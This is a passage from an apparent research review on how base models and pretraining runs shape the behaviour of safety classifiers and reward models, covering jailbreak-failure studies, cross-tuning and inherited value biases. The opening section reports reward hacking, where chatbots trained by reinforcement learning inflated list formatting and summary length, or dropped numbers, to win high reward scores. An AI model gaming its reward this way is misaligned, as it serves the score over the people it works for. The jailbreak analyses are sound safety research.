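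The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the others, so it might share some of their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those preferences. On summaries, PaLM 2 also favoured the ensemble from five pretraining runs. On assistant replies, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly.

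Neither kind of ensemble prevented reward hacking. In one experiment, the share of assistant replies written as lists rose to about 50% during reinforcement learning, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the chatbot was trained on people's preferences between summaries. When it was trained on a reward for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave high scores to outputs with these changes, so the average score was also high.

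The same limit should apply to safety classifiers. An ensemble of classifiers from several pretraining runs can reduce errors peculiar to one run, but it can't correct a mistake they all make, whether it comes from the labels or the pretraining text.

Human comparisons show only which response is better, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its fit to the data. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a penalty that kept the scores near zero before they could sensibly combine the models in an ensemble. Safety classifiers that learn from a separate label for each text can be combined without this penalty.

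### Which requests get refused, and how many

The largest nested experiment tested chatbots' refusals of harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) produced 150 chat models with one billion weights each. These models generate answers and refusals rather than classifying text, so the results apply to safety classifiers only by analogy.

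The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a text collection filtered and mixed in a particular way. The researchers fine-tuned all 75 base models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did this twice for each model, with different seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

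Every model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and WildGuard marked which responses were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the proportion of its coherent responses that were not refusals. The researchers correlated these rates between models and corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
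|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Replacing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and replacing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. If we treat the distance from a perfect correlation as the total variation, the pretraining run accounts for about 78% of it, the data recipe for 14% and the later seed for 7%.

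The results were different for average failure rates, where the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the later seed for 19%. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the run. Still, the contrast suggests that a developer could use the data recipe to make refusals more common but have little control over which requests get through.

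Even average failure rates are hard to compare with one model per recipe. When Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes using a single model from each, 23.4% of comparisons reversed the order given by all six models. The pattern of failures also identified the pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, the researchers compared one model's failure rates with those of every model trained with the other fine-tuning seed. The most similar model always came from the same run, and it still did 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

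### Checking the judge and the safety data

WildGuard's errors could have exaggerated the result. Two models from the same run may give nearly identical responses, and WildGuard would then make the same errors on both. It missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, but an audit of those labels lowered the estimate to about 28%.

Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had produced them or what WildGuard had decided. The correlation between models' failures was still 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs. WildGuard's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203, so WildGuard may have inflated the gap. The human estimate, with a 95% range of 0.036 to 0.294, is too imprecise to show by how much.

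The gap does not seem to depend on one set of safety examples. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in the first stage of training after pretraining with examples from other public sources. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the old ones. The drop was also similar in smaller models, at 0.204 with 150 million weights and 0.211 with 300 million.

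### Repeating a run from the same seed

Reusing a base model's pretraining seed may not reproduce the model exactly, even though the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues tried twice to recreate one of the DataDecide models this way, and the starting weights matched the original's exactly. But GPUs, the processors used for training, may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a short test of several runs from the same seed, the weights differed after one step.

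These tiny differences grew during pretraining until the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The researchers then gave the reruns the same safety training as the original. The average correlation was 0.985 between models from the same run, 0.844 between models from different runs among the three that shared a seed, and 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds. Two further runs shared either the starting weights or the data order with the original, and neither factor alone detectably increased the correlation.

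The finished weights are therefore what matters, and the pretraining seed does little to determine them. A company that deletes a base model and later repeats the pretraining with the same code, data and seed should treat the result as a new base model. All the reruns either copied a single base model or combined its settings with those of one other, so the exact correlations may differ for other base models.

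### Differences that appear only after further training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied the last part of the pretraining data instead of the seed. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different type of source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. All six then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals.

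At this point, the web and safety copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The researchers then trained all the copies on the same pairs of better and worse answers, chosen mainly for helpfulness. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by an average of 32.2 points, and the safety copy's fell by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had a similar effect. The two copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by only 6.1.

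The safety text gave more protection when it came last. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusals fell by 2.6 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the copy trained on it first. Results on two other sets differed in the same direction. Exposure to refusals alone doesn't explain the effect, because a collection of texts about norms for AI contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

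The effect may be small in base models trained for a long time. When the final 500 million tokens equalled about 1% of the earlier training, the safety copy kept 9.1 more points of refusals than the web copy. The difference fell to 3.0 points at 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, and to about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so the extra refusals don't show better judgment about harm.

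This experiment can't be used to estimate the effect of a pretraining run, because the copies read different texts. It does suggest that two safety classifiers with the same validation score could respond differently to the same additional labels, which is a risk for developers who update their classifiers. Lu and colleagues tested only models that generate text, and nobody has shown that this happens with classifiers.

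### Why the 2021 result looks so different

Zhong and colleagues found that the fine-tuning seed mattered several times more than the pretraining run, while Chang and colleagues found almost the reverse. The next table puts the nested experiments on a common scale. Each base share is calculated from the published figures, comparing only models with the same pretraining data or data recipe.

| Models and measure | Test items | New output layer? | Base share |
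|---|---|---|---|
| BERT in five sizes, whether each inference is correct | familiar | yes | 15% to 33% |
| 25 BERT runs, answer to each inference | familiar | yes | 35% |
| 25 BERT runs, answer to each HANS item | shifted | yes | 35% |
| 25 BERT runs, one gender-bias score per system | shifted | yes, with BERT's weights fixed | about two thirds or more |
| T5 reward models, choice between two responses | shifted | not reported | 26% to 49% |
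| Chat models, failure rate on each prompt | jailbreaks | no | 92% |
| Chat models, whether a prompt works at least 90% of the time | jailbreaks | no | 36% |

Sellam and colleagues' results only partly support the explanation that the later experiments used less familiar items, for which the labels do less to determine the answers. The pretraining run changed more answers on HANS than on familiar items, but so did the fine-tuning seed, and the base share stayed at 35%. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that appeared in the training data, but the safety training still included other jailbreaks, so the remaining prompts were more familiar than they might seem.

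The fine-tuning seed may also have mattered more in the BERT experiments because those models had new output layers, whose starting weights depend on the seed, while the chat models kept the output layer from pretraining. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The gender-bias system also had new layers, yet the pretraining run still dominated, and Alderete and colleagues found no sign that safety classifiers vary less between seeds when they keep the original output layer.

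The last two rows of the table point to a third explanation, the choice of statistic, because they describe the same chat models and prompts. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable if it got past a model's refusals at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable for one model was also reliable for another model from the same run 75.0% of the time, and for a model from a different run of the same recipe 60.9% of the time. The ratio of the disagreement rates, 25.0% to 39.1%, gives a base share of 36%, whereas the corrected correlations gave 92%.

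The two figures differ because a cut-off, like a classifier's threshold, can turn a small change in the rate into a complete disagreement. Noise from using 20 responses causes more such disagreements, and the researchers removed it only from the correlations. Zhong and colleagues counted correct and incorrect answers, which also depend on a cut-off, so much of the apparent conflict may come from comparing yes-or-no outcomes in one experiment with corrected rates in the other.

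This is an interpretation, because no experiment has varied the items, the output layer and the measure one at a time while keeping the models otherwise the same. The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. Even on the same task with the same size of BERT, the base share was 20% in Zhong and colleagues' experiment and 35% in MultiBERTs, largely because fine-tuning noise was lower in MultiBERTs.

### What to expect from safety classifiers

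A safety classifier that answers with a word keeps its original output layer, as Chang and colleagues' chat models do. But its users mostly see yes-or-no verdicts, like those Zhong and colleagues counted. The pretraining run might therefore strongly affect how such a classifier ranks unfamiliar prompts, while its verdicts on prompts near the threshold might depend more on the fine-tuning seed. Researchers could check this by reporting the base share for both scores and verdicts.

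The base share is less certain for larger models. It fell with size in the experiments on BERT and T5, but it was between 92% and 94% at all three sizes of Chang and colleagues' chat models. Many current safety classifiers have about eight billion weights, more than any model in the nested experiments.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a safety classifier on harm labels, although doing so would now take only modest compute for small models. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a one-billion-weight model and about 30 for all its later training. Because DataDecide's pretraining runs are public, other researchers would only need to do the fine-tuning to learn how much two classifiers can differ when their base models have the same data and architecture. Without that figure, researchers comparing model families can't tell whether a difference comes from the families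 or from the particular runs their developers released.

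## Changing the base model while keeping the labels fixed

Developers usually choose between model families, such as Llama and Qwen, and rarely between two pretraining runs of the same model. Researchers can measure how that choice affects a classifier's verdicts by fine-tuning each base model on the same labels and comparing the results. Comparing released classifiers can't isolate the base model's effect if their labels also differ. On the *TRACE* benchmark, for example, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 score of 88.4% on prompts and Llama Guard 3 8B had 73.1%, but the two differ in both labels and base model.

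### How to run a base swap

In a fair swap, every base model gets the same examples, written policy and number of fine-tuning seeds. After fine-tuning, researchers match the classifiers' operating points and measure how far disagreement between base models exceeds the noise floor on prompts that the labels don't settle.

Training settings are harder to hold constant, because a learning rate that suits one base model may be too high or too low for another. If researchers use one rate for all, a base model may do badly only because the rate doesn't suit it. If they tune each base model separately, the settings differ, but the comparison is closer to what a developer would do. A reasonable compromise is to give every base model the same number of tuning trials and also report one set of results at shared settings.

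The effect of a fine-tuning method can also depend on the base model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared four methods that train only a small number of weights, but on chatbots rather than classifiers. The two that adjust the model's internals, including LoRA, tended to make the chatbots safer, while the two that train only extra input tended to make them less safe. The size of each method's effect seemed to vary with the base model, although only one pairwise difference was statistically significant.

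Using one seed per base model is especially risky when the classifier is tested on prompts unlike its training data. Alderete and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder and a decoder, and measured the share of unfamiliar harmless prompts that each wrongly flagged. The standard deviation between seeds was 8.8 to 19.6 percentage points. With that much variation, the formula for the smallest detectable difference implies that even five seeds per base model would reliably reveal only gaps of at least about 16 to 35 points.

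### Why a swap needs two label sets

Suppose changing the base model from A to B adds 5 points of disagreement above the noise floor. Whether that is a lot depends on how much disagreement changing the labels would add, which an experiment with one label set can't measure.

An experiment with one label set can also misestimate the effect of the base model. In the first invented grid of flag rates, A's rate was 0.30 higher than B's with label set 1 and 0.50 higher with label set 2. A researcher who used only one set would report one of these figures as the effect of the base model and miss the interaction. Cross-tuning solves both problems and requires 20 classifiers for two base models, two label sets and five seeds.

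An experiment can isolate the effect of the labeling policy by having people label the same texts under two policies, or the effect of the texts by having them label different texts under one policy.

### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky introduced the term cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a study of where language models' human-like errors of judgment come from. They took two base models whose training data is public, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and fine-tuned each one separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 contains conversations with an assistant, and Flan contains single questions and answers from over 1,000 language tasks. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models.

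Each model was then tested for 32 cognitive biases, most of them with 1,000 test cases each. The tests compare a neutral question with a version that adds a biasing element. In the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses what share of a resource to allocate, either directly or after being asked whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means the added element made no systematic difference.

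The table gives average scores over three seeds for four of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is) and the framing effect vary almost entirely with the base model, while loss aversion varies with the dataset. The halo effect, in which one good trait influences the whole judgment, depends on the combination of the two. Fine-tuning on Tulu-2 gives a higher score than fine-tuning on Flan when the base model is OLMo, but a lower score when it is T5.

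To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point. They grouped the points by base model or by dataset and calculated each grouping's silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. They repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had built by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations.

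| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model works better in every column, but a silhouette score of 0.1 still means the groups overlap heavily. The Llama 2 and Mistral result is weak evidence on its own. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping would come up by chance one time in ten.

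The overlap is large because individual models vary a lot with the seed. Itzhak and colleagues published the scores for every seed, which makes it possible to split the variance by source and correct for seed noise. Across all 32 biases combined, the fine-tuning seed accounts for about 78% of the variance between the 12 models, the base model for 12%, the dataset for 6% and the interaction for 4%. These rough estimates, from three seeds per combination, support the paper's conclusion that the base model matters more than the instruction dataset, by a factor of about two, but not its description of the seed's effect as small, at least for a single model's score on a single bias.

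The base effect here also includes some differences in training. OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps with batches of 128 examples, and T5 for about 16,000 steps with batches of 64, so T5 processed roughly 1 million examples, compared with about 700,000 for OLMo. The researchers chose this pair because the fine-tuned versions already showed opposite tendencies on some biases, so a randomly chosen pair might differ less.

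The result applies to safety classifiers only for prompts that the labels don't settle. Neither instruction dataset was designed to teach or remove cognitive biases, whereas harm labels directly train a classifier's verdicts. On familiar kinds of harm, the labels should therefore matter much more than the datasets did in this experiment.

### Changing only the pretraining text

OLMo and T5 differ in many ways, so a cross-tuning experiment can't show which difference matters. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, varied only the pretraining text. They continued pretraining RoBERTa, an older model, separately on four collections: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. The collections were about the same size, and the researchers filtered out posts that seemed hateful. They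 then fine-tuned all four versions, with the same settings, to detect hate speech and false political claims.

The table shows balanced accuracy on one of the two hate speech datasets and on the political claims, along with scores for hate speech against four groups.

| Added text | All hate speech | Against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against white people | Against men | Political claims |
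|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 88.8 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 88.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 |

Overall hate speech scores differ by only 0.4 points, but scores for each of the ten targeted groups differ by more, and those for men differ by 3.2 points. Feng and colleagues give no margins of error for individual groups, and scores for smaller groups vary more by chance. But the pattern is fairly consistent. For six of the ten groups, including Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, both classifiers whose base models were trained on left-leaning text did better than both whose base models were trained on right-leaning text.

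The researchers also report that right-leaning text helped with hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their figures support this for white people but not for men, for whom right-leaning news gave the best score and right-leaning Reddit the worst.

The classifiers tended to be stricter about political claims from sources on the other side. Those whose base models were trained on left-leaning text were better at catching false claims from right-leaning outlets and worse at catching them from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. Those whose base models were trained on right-leaning text showed the opposite pattern. In one example, both classifiers with left-leaning text correctly rejected a claim by Donald Trump about record crime, while both with right-leaning text accepted it. The results were reversed for a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices.

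Only the hate speech results clearly show classifiers with nearly equal accuracy behaving differently. On political claims, overall accuracy differed by 2.6 points, and both classifiers whose base models were further trained on right-leaning text did significantly worse than one built on the original RoBERTa. Some of the differences between sources may therefore come from a general loss of accuracy.

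This experiment gives the clearest evidence that ordinary pretraining text can change how a harm classifier treats different groups, because the tokenizer, size, design and training settings were all the same. However, RoBERTa is much smaller than current safety classifiers, and text added at the end of pretraining may have more influence than the same text mixed in throughout.

### Three base models for one companion classifier

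*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety classifier for AI companions, chatbots that act as a user's friend or partner. The classifier is trained to detect harms such as manipulation and control, as well as more familiar ones such as hate speech. Claude Sonnet 5 supplied the labels. To choose a base model, the researchers fine-tuned three candidates on the same 16,846 examples with the same LoRA settings and the same single seed.

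They published accuracy and F1 scores on 857 test items, from which the number of each kind of mistake follows.

| Base model | Accuracy | Harmful items caught, of 528 | Harmless items flagged, of 329 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.5% | 390 (74%) | 89 (27%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.3% | 414 (78%) | 158 (48%) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 67.0% | 328 (62%) | 83 (25%) |

The classifiers built on Qwen3 and Qwen3Guard are almost equally accurate, differing by only 11 items. But one flagged 572 items and the other 411, so they disagreed on at least 161 of the 857, or 19%. One also blocks nearly twice as many harmless responses as the other, which a company could miss if it compared only their accuracy.

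This difference probably doesn't come from pretraining, because Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and the effects of training on them carry over into any further fine-tuning. Llama Guard 3 was also already trained on safety labels. The experiment therefore compares two existing safety classifiers with one general model, and can't separate the influence of the model family from that of the older labels.

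The gap of about 5 points between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3 is less likely to be due to chance, since Alderete and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.0 points in balanced accuracy between seeds. But without repeated runs, the variation between seeds on this task is unknown. The shared learning rate may also have suited Llama Guard 3 better. Because the two classifiers are not equally accurate, some of their disagreement must reflect ability rather than leaning.

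The researchers also did not match the classifiers' operating points. Qwen3 raised more false alarms but also caught more harms, as would happen if its threshold were lower. A different threshold might remove much of the difference between these classifiers, but the published scores don't show how much.

Fine-tuning also reversed which model caught more of the harmful items. Under their own policies, Llama Guard 3 had caught 23% and Qwen3Guard 47%. After fine-tuning on the companion labels, Llama Guard 3 caught 74% and Qwen3Guard 62%. A base model that flags few harmful items before fine-tuning may therefore flag many afterwards.

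Liao and colleagues also changed the training data for one base model, Llama Guard 3. The main version of the data cuts each harmful conversation off at the first harmful response, while the alternative uses whole conversations. Training on whole conversations raised the share of harmless items flagged from 27% to 46%. That is almost as large as the effect of keeping the original data and switching the base model to Qwen3. The researchers didn't train Qwen3 on whole conversations, so it is unknown whether the two effects add up or overlap.

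### When the difference is mostly ability

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, give an example in which the base model mainly affects the classifier's ability. They trained three vision-language models on the same data to detect sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. On a test with 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets, accuracy was 85.9% with InternVL3 8B, 87.6% with Qwen3-VL 4B and 91.1% with Qwen3-VL 8B.

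The published scores imply that the three classifiers wrongly flagged 26, 26 and 28 harmless sets. Their false positive rates were almost equal, at 9% to 10%, but they missed 55, 45 and 23 harmful sets. Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the base models understand images. That seems the most likely explanation, because better image understanding would help a classifier find harm without making it generally stricter.

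Ability also dominates the results of *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026). The paper trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on AEGIS 2.0, a public dataset of labelled conversations, but tested them on 200 texts from ToxiGen. Their accuracy was 90%, 80% and 98.5% respectively. Adjusting the thresholds would not make the classifiers interchangeable, because with thresholds low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts, they wrongly flagged 59, 83 and 3 of the 100 harmless ones.

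The paper's main aim was to find mathematical guarantees. Kezins and colleagues fitted a smooth probability distribution to each classifier's hidden states for 10,000 toxic texts, then calculated how much of that distribution lay above the threshold. The share was highest for GPT-2, the least accurate classifier, at 90%, compared with 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

This reversal is weak evidence about the base models. The researchers used a different threshold and a different kind of distribution for each classifier, and with the lower thresholds BERT's figure rose from 55% to 100%. They also trained the classifiers differently. They trained all the weights of BERT and GPT-2, with two passes through the data for BERT and one for GPT-2, but trained Llama for one pass with LoRA and a much higher learning rate. The experiment shows that one dataset can produce very different classifiers, but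 it can't isolate the effect of the base model.

### Two base models with nearly equal scores

The best example of similar accuracy but different behaviour comes from *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on the same 1.91 million examples to build a safety classifier for 17 languages. On held-out prompts from a source seen in training, their F1 scores were 87.1% and 86.0%. *PolyGuard* then tested both models on harmful texts from other sources.

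| Source of harmful texts | Caught with Qwen2.5 7B | Caught with Ministral 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, chatbot conversations | 90.7% | 90.5% | 0.1 |
| ToxicChat, chatbot conversations | 97.7% | 97.4% | 0.3 |
| English toxic texts | 85.3% | 82.6% | 2.7 |
| Ukrainian toxic texts | 65.2% | 55.5% | 9.7 |
| Thai toxic tweets | 46.5% | 35.8% | 10.7 |

The differences are tiny for chatbot conversations, which resemble the training data, and reach about 10 points for Ukrainian and Thai. Thai is one of the 17 training languages and Ukrainian isn't, so a lack of labels in a language can't fully explain the differences. A plausible cause is that Qwen2.5 was trained on more or better text in these languages before fine-tuning.

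These test sets contain only harmful texts, and the Ministral classifier caught fewer in each, so its threshold could be effectively higher. But a generally higher threshold would probably have lowered its BeaverTails result too. Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with another seed.

A smaller experiment suggests the same conclusion. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) trained the DuoGuard classifier on the same dataset with three small base models. In English, average F1 scores were 75.7% with Llama 3.2 1B and 74.9% with Qwen2.5 0.5B. Llama was also 2.5 points ahead in French, but 2.6 points behind in German. Differences this small could easily come from the random seed.

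The MOOD benchmark gives similar evidence. At matched operating points, its classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B differed much more on jailbreaks than on familiar unsafe conversations. Together with PolyGuard, this makes it fairly likely that classifiers with similar validation scores can differ substantially on inputs unlike their training data because of their base models. An experiment with several seeds would make the case much stronger.

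### A cross-tuned safety classifier

PolyGuard also trained each base model on parts of its dataset. One part has 1.47 million machine-translated examples from WildGuardMix, and the other has about 430,000 natural conversations between people and chatbots, labeled by GPT-4o. This was in effect a small cross-tuning experiment on safety classifiers, although its purpose was to find the best training data.

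| Test set and measure | Qwen2.5, translated | Ministral, translated | Qwen2.5, natural | Ministral, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated WildGuardMix prompts and responses, F1 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| Four multilingual safety datasets, F1 | 74.6 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| Harmful texts from other sources, share caught | 79.8 | 77.1 | 82.3 | 85.8 |

On WildGuardMix material, changing the training data moves the score by about 20 points and changing the base model moves it by about 1. The labels therefore account for over 99% of the variance in that row. This share is high partly because the translated training examples come from the same source as the test, while the other training dataset doesn't cover that source.

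On harmful texts from other sources, the labels account for 76% of the variance, the interaction for 24% and the base model's main effect for less than 1%. The choice of base model still matters, but which model does better depends on the data. Qwen2.5 is 2.7 points ahead with the translated data, and Ministral is 3.5 points ahead with the natural conversations. These differences nearly cancel in the main effect because they have opposite signs.

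With OLMo and T5, by contrast, the base model mattered about twice as much as the dataset, probably because the instruction datasets had little to do with cognitive biases. PolyGuard's figures are averages over whole test sets, which can hide opposite verdicts on individual prompts. Each combination was run only once, so seed noise may also have contributed to the interaction.

### What else changes with the base model

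Even a careful swap changes several things at once. The table lists the main ones and how researchers can limit their effect.

| What changes | How it can distort the comparison | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which divides text into tokens | The same token limit cuts texts off at different points | Shorten texts before tokenizing them |
| Chat template, the markers around each turn | An unfamiliar template can make a base model look worse | Use each model's own template, then repeat with plain text |
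| Size | A larger model may simply be more able | Match sizes, or test several sizes in each family |
| Best learning rate | A shared rate favours the model it suits | Give each model the same number of tuning trials |
| Design of the output | A new output layer adds random starting weights | Use the same design for every model |
| Earlier tuning | Instruction tuning or older safety labels affect the verdicts | Compare pretrained-only versions as well |
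| Source of the labels | Labels from a related model may favour one family | Use human labels or an unrelated labelling model |

When classifiers have a token limit, a base model whose tokenizer divides the same text into fewer tokens would process more of a long prompt, which could look like better judgment. In the experiments by Alderete and colleagues, the classifiers that answer with a word process only 128 tokens, and 81% of the adversarial harmful prompts in one test set were longer.

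Model size can have as large an effect as model family. PolyGuard also has a version built on Qwen2.5 0.5B. Compared with the Qwen2.5 7B version, its F1 score on familiar prompts is only 3.4 points lower, but its detection rate is 9 points lower on the Thai tweets and 4 points higher on the English toxic texts. The Ministral and Qwen2.5 7B classifiers differ by similar amounts, so comparing models that differ in both size and family can't show which is responsible.

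Results also vary with the fine-tuning method. Alderete and colleagues gave their encoder and decoder new output layers and fine-tuned each model in two ways, with LoRA and by training all the weights. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, the four combinations had flag rates 24 to 59 percentage points higher than an eight-billion-weight model that followed written instructions without fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned encoder flagged the fewest prompts of the four. The estimated gap between the two base models could therefore depend on which fine-tuning method a researcher used.

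Researchers who control all of these can still conclude only that two particular base models differ. To attribute the difference to the model families rather than to individual pretraining runs, they would need several independently pretrained models from each family, and companies rarely release those.

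## Tracing a bias back to the untuned base model

A base swap can show that two classifiers trained on the same labels treat some prompts differently, but not where the difference began. The base models may have differed before fine-tuning, or the difference may have developed during it, for instance because the shared learning rate suited one model better. To tell which, researchers need to examine the base models before fine-tuning. The most thorough study of this kind concerns reward models.

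### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks all possible one-token answers without sampling noise.

In 2025, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers introduced the method and applied it to ten leading public reward models. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their rankings differed. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

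The 2026 paper tests whether this difference is systematic. Four of the ten models are built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The researchers grouped words using a psychology dictionary that separates agency, or individual goals ("success", "skills"), from communion, or relationships ("friends", "love"). Scoring a whole vocabulary takes a separate run for every token, so for the main comparison they scored only 263 dictionary words, on 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

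When asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. Cohen's d was 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups' averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart.

The reversal is an important check because a reward model might score a word highly whatever the question, perhaps because the word is common, and so rank it high as both the best and the worst thing. In a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama models did for both kinds of question. Only words about care showed the clear reversal that a real difference in values would predict.

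The leaning is also relative, because even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their highest-scoring tokens. When the researchers searched the full vocabulary, the top ten tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models, and 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models.

Comparing these public models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because they also differ in size, training data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama models has more than eight billion.

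### The same split before reward training

If the reward models inherited their leanings, the language models they started from should have them too. Christian and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same 54 questions. Instead of reward scores, they recorded the log probability each model gave to each of 82 dictionary nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

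The same split appeared, including the reversal for questions about the worst thing (F = 58.3 for the interaction, p < 0.001). It also appeared in the versions of the two models that had only been pretrained (F = 43.2, p < 0.001). The leaning therefore existed before instruction tuning and before training on any reward model's preference labels.

*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found a similar link in models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. Their gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to correlated strongly with the bias of the pretrained model. That is less surprising, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged, whereas a base model's bias has to persist through further training to appear in a reward model or safety classifier.

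### Reading a reward from two language models

Log probabilities and reward scores are different quantities, but a formula connects them. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result of this training is

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) × e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability a model gives to answer y after prompt x, r is the reward, β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

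r(x,y) = (1/β) × [log π_new(y|x) − log π_old(y|x)] + (1/β) × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking by reward. Anyone who has both models can recover that ranking from the models' log probabilities without seeing the reward. The score computed this way is called the implicit reward.

The algebra works for any two models that give every possible answer some probability. Normally, developers train the new model from the old one, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) explains. Christian and colleagues instead treated Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one. Meta did not train Llama from Gemma, so this implicit reward describes how the two models differ rather than a reward used in training.

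The plain log ratio has a practical flaw. A vocabulary contains many tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer, and tiny differences between tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the old model's probability and q for the new model's, the mixture-weighted score is

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

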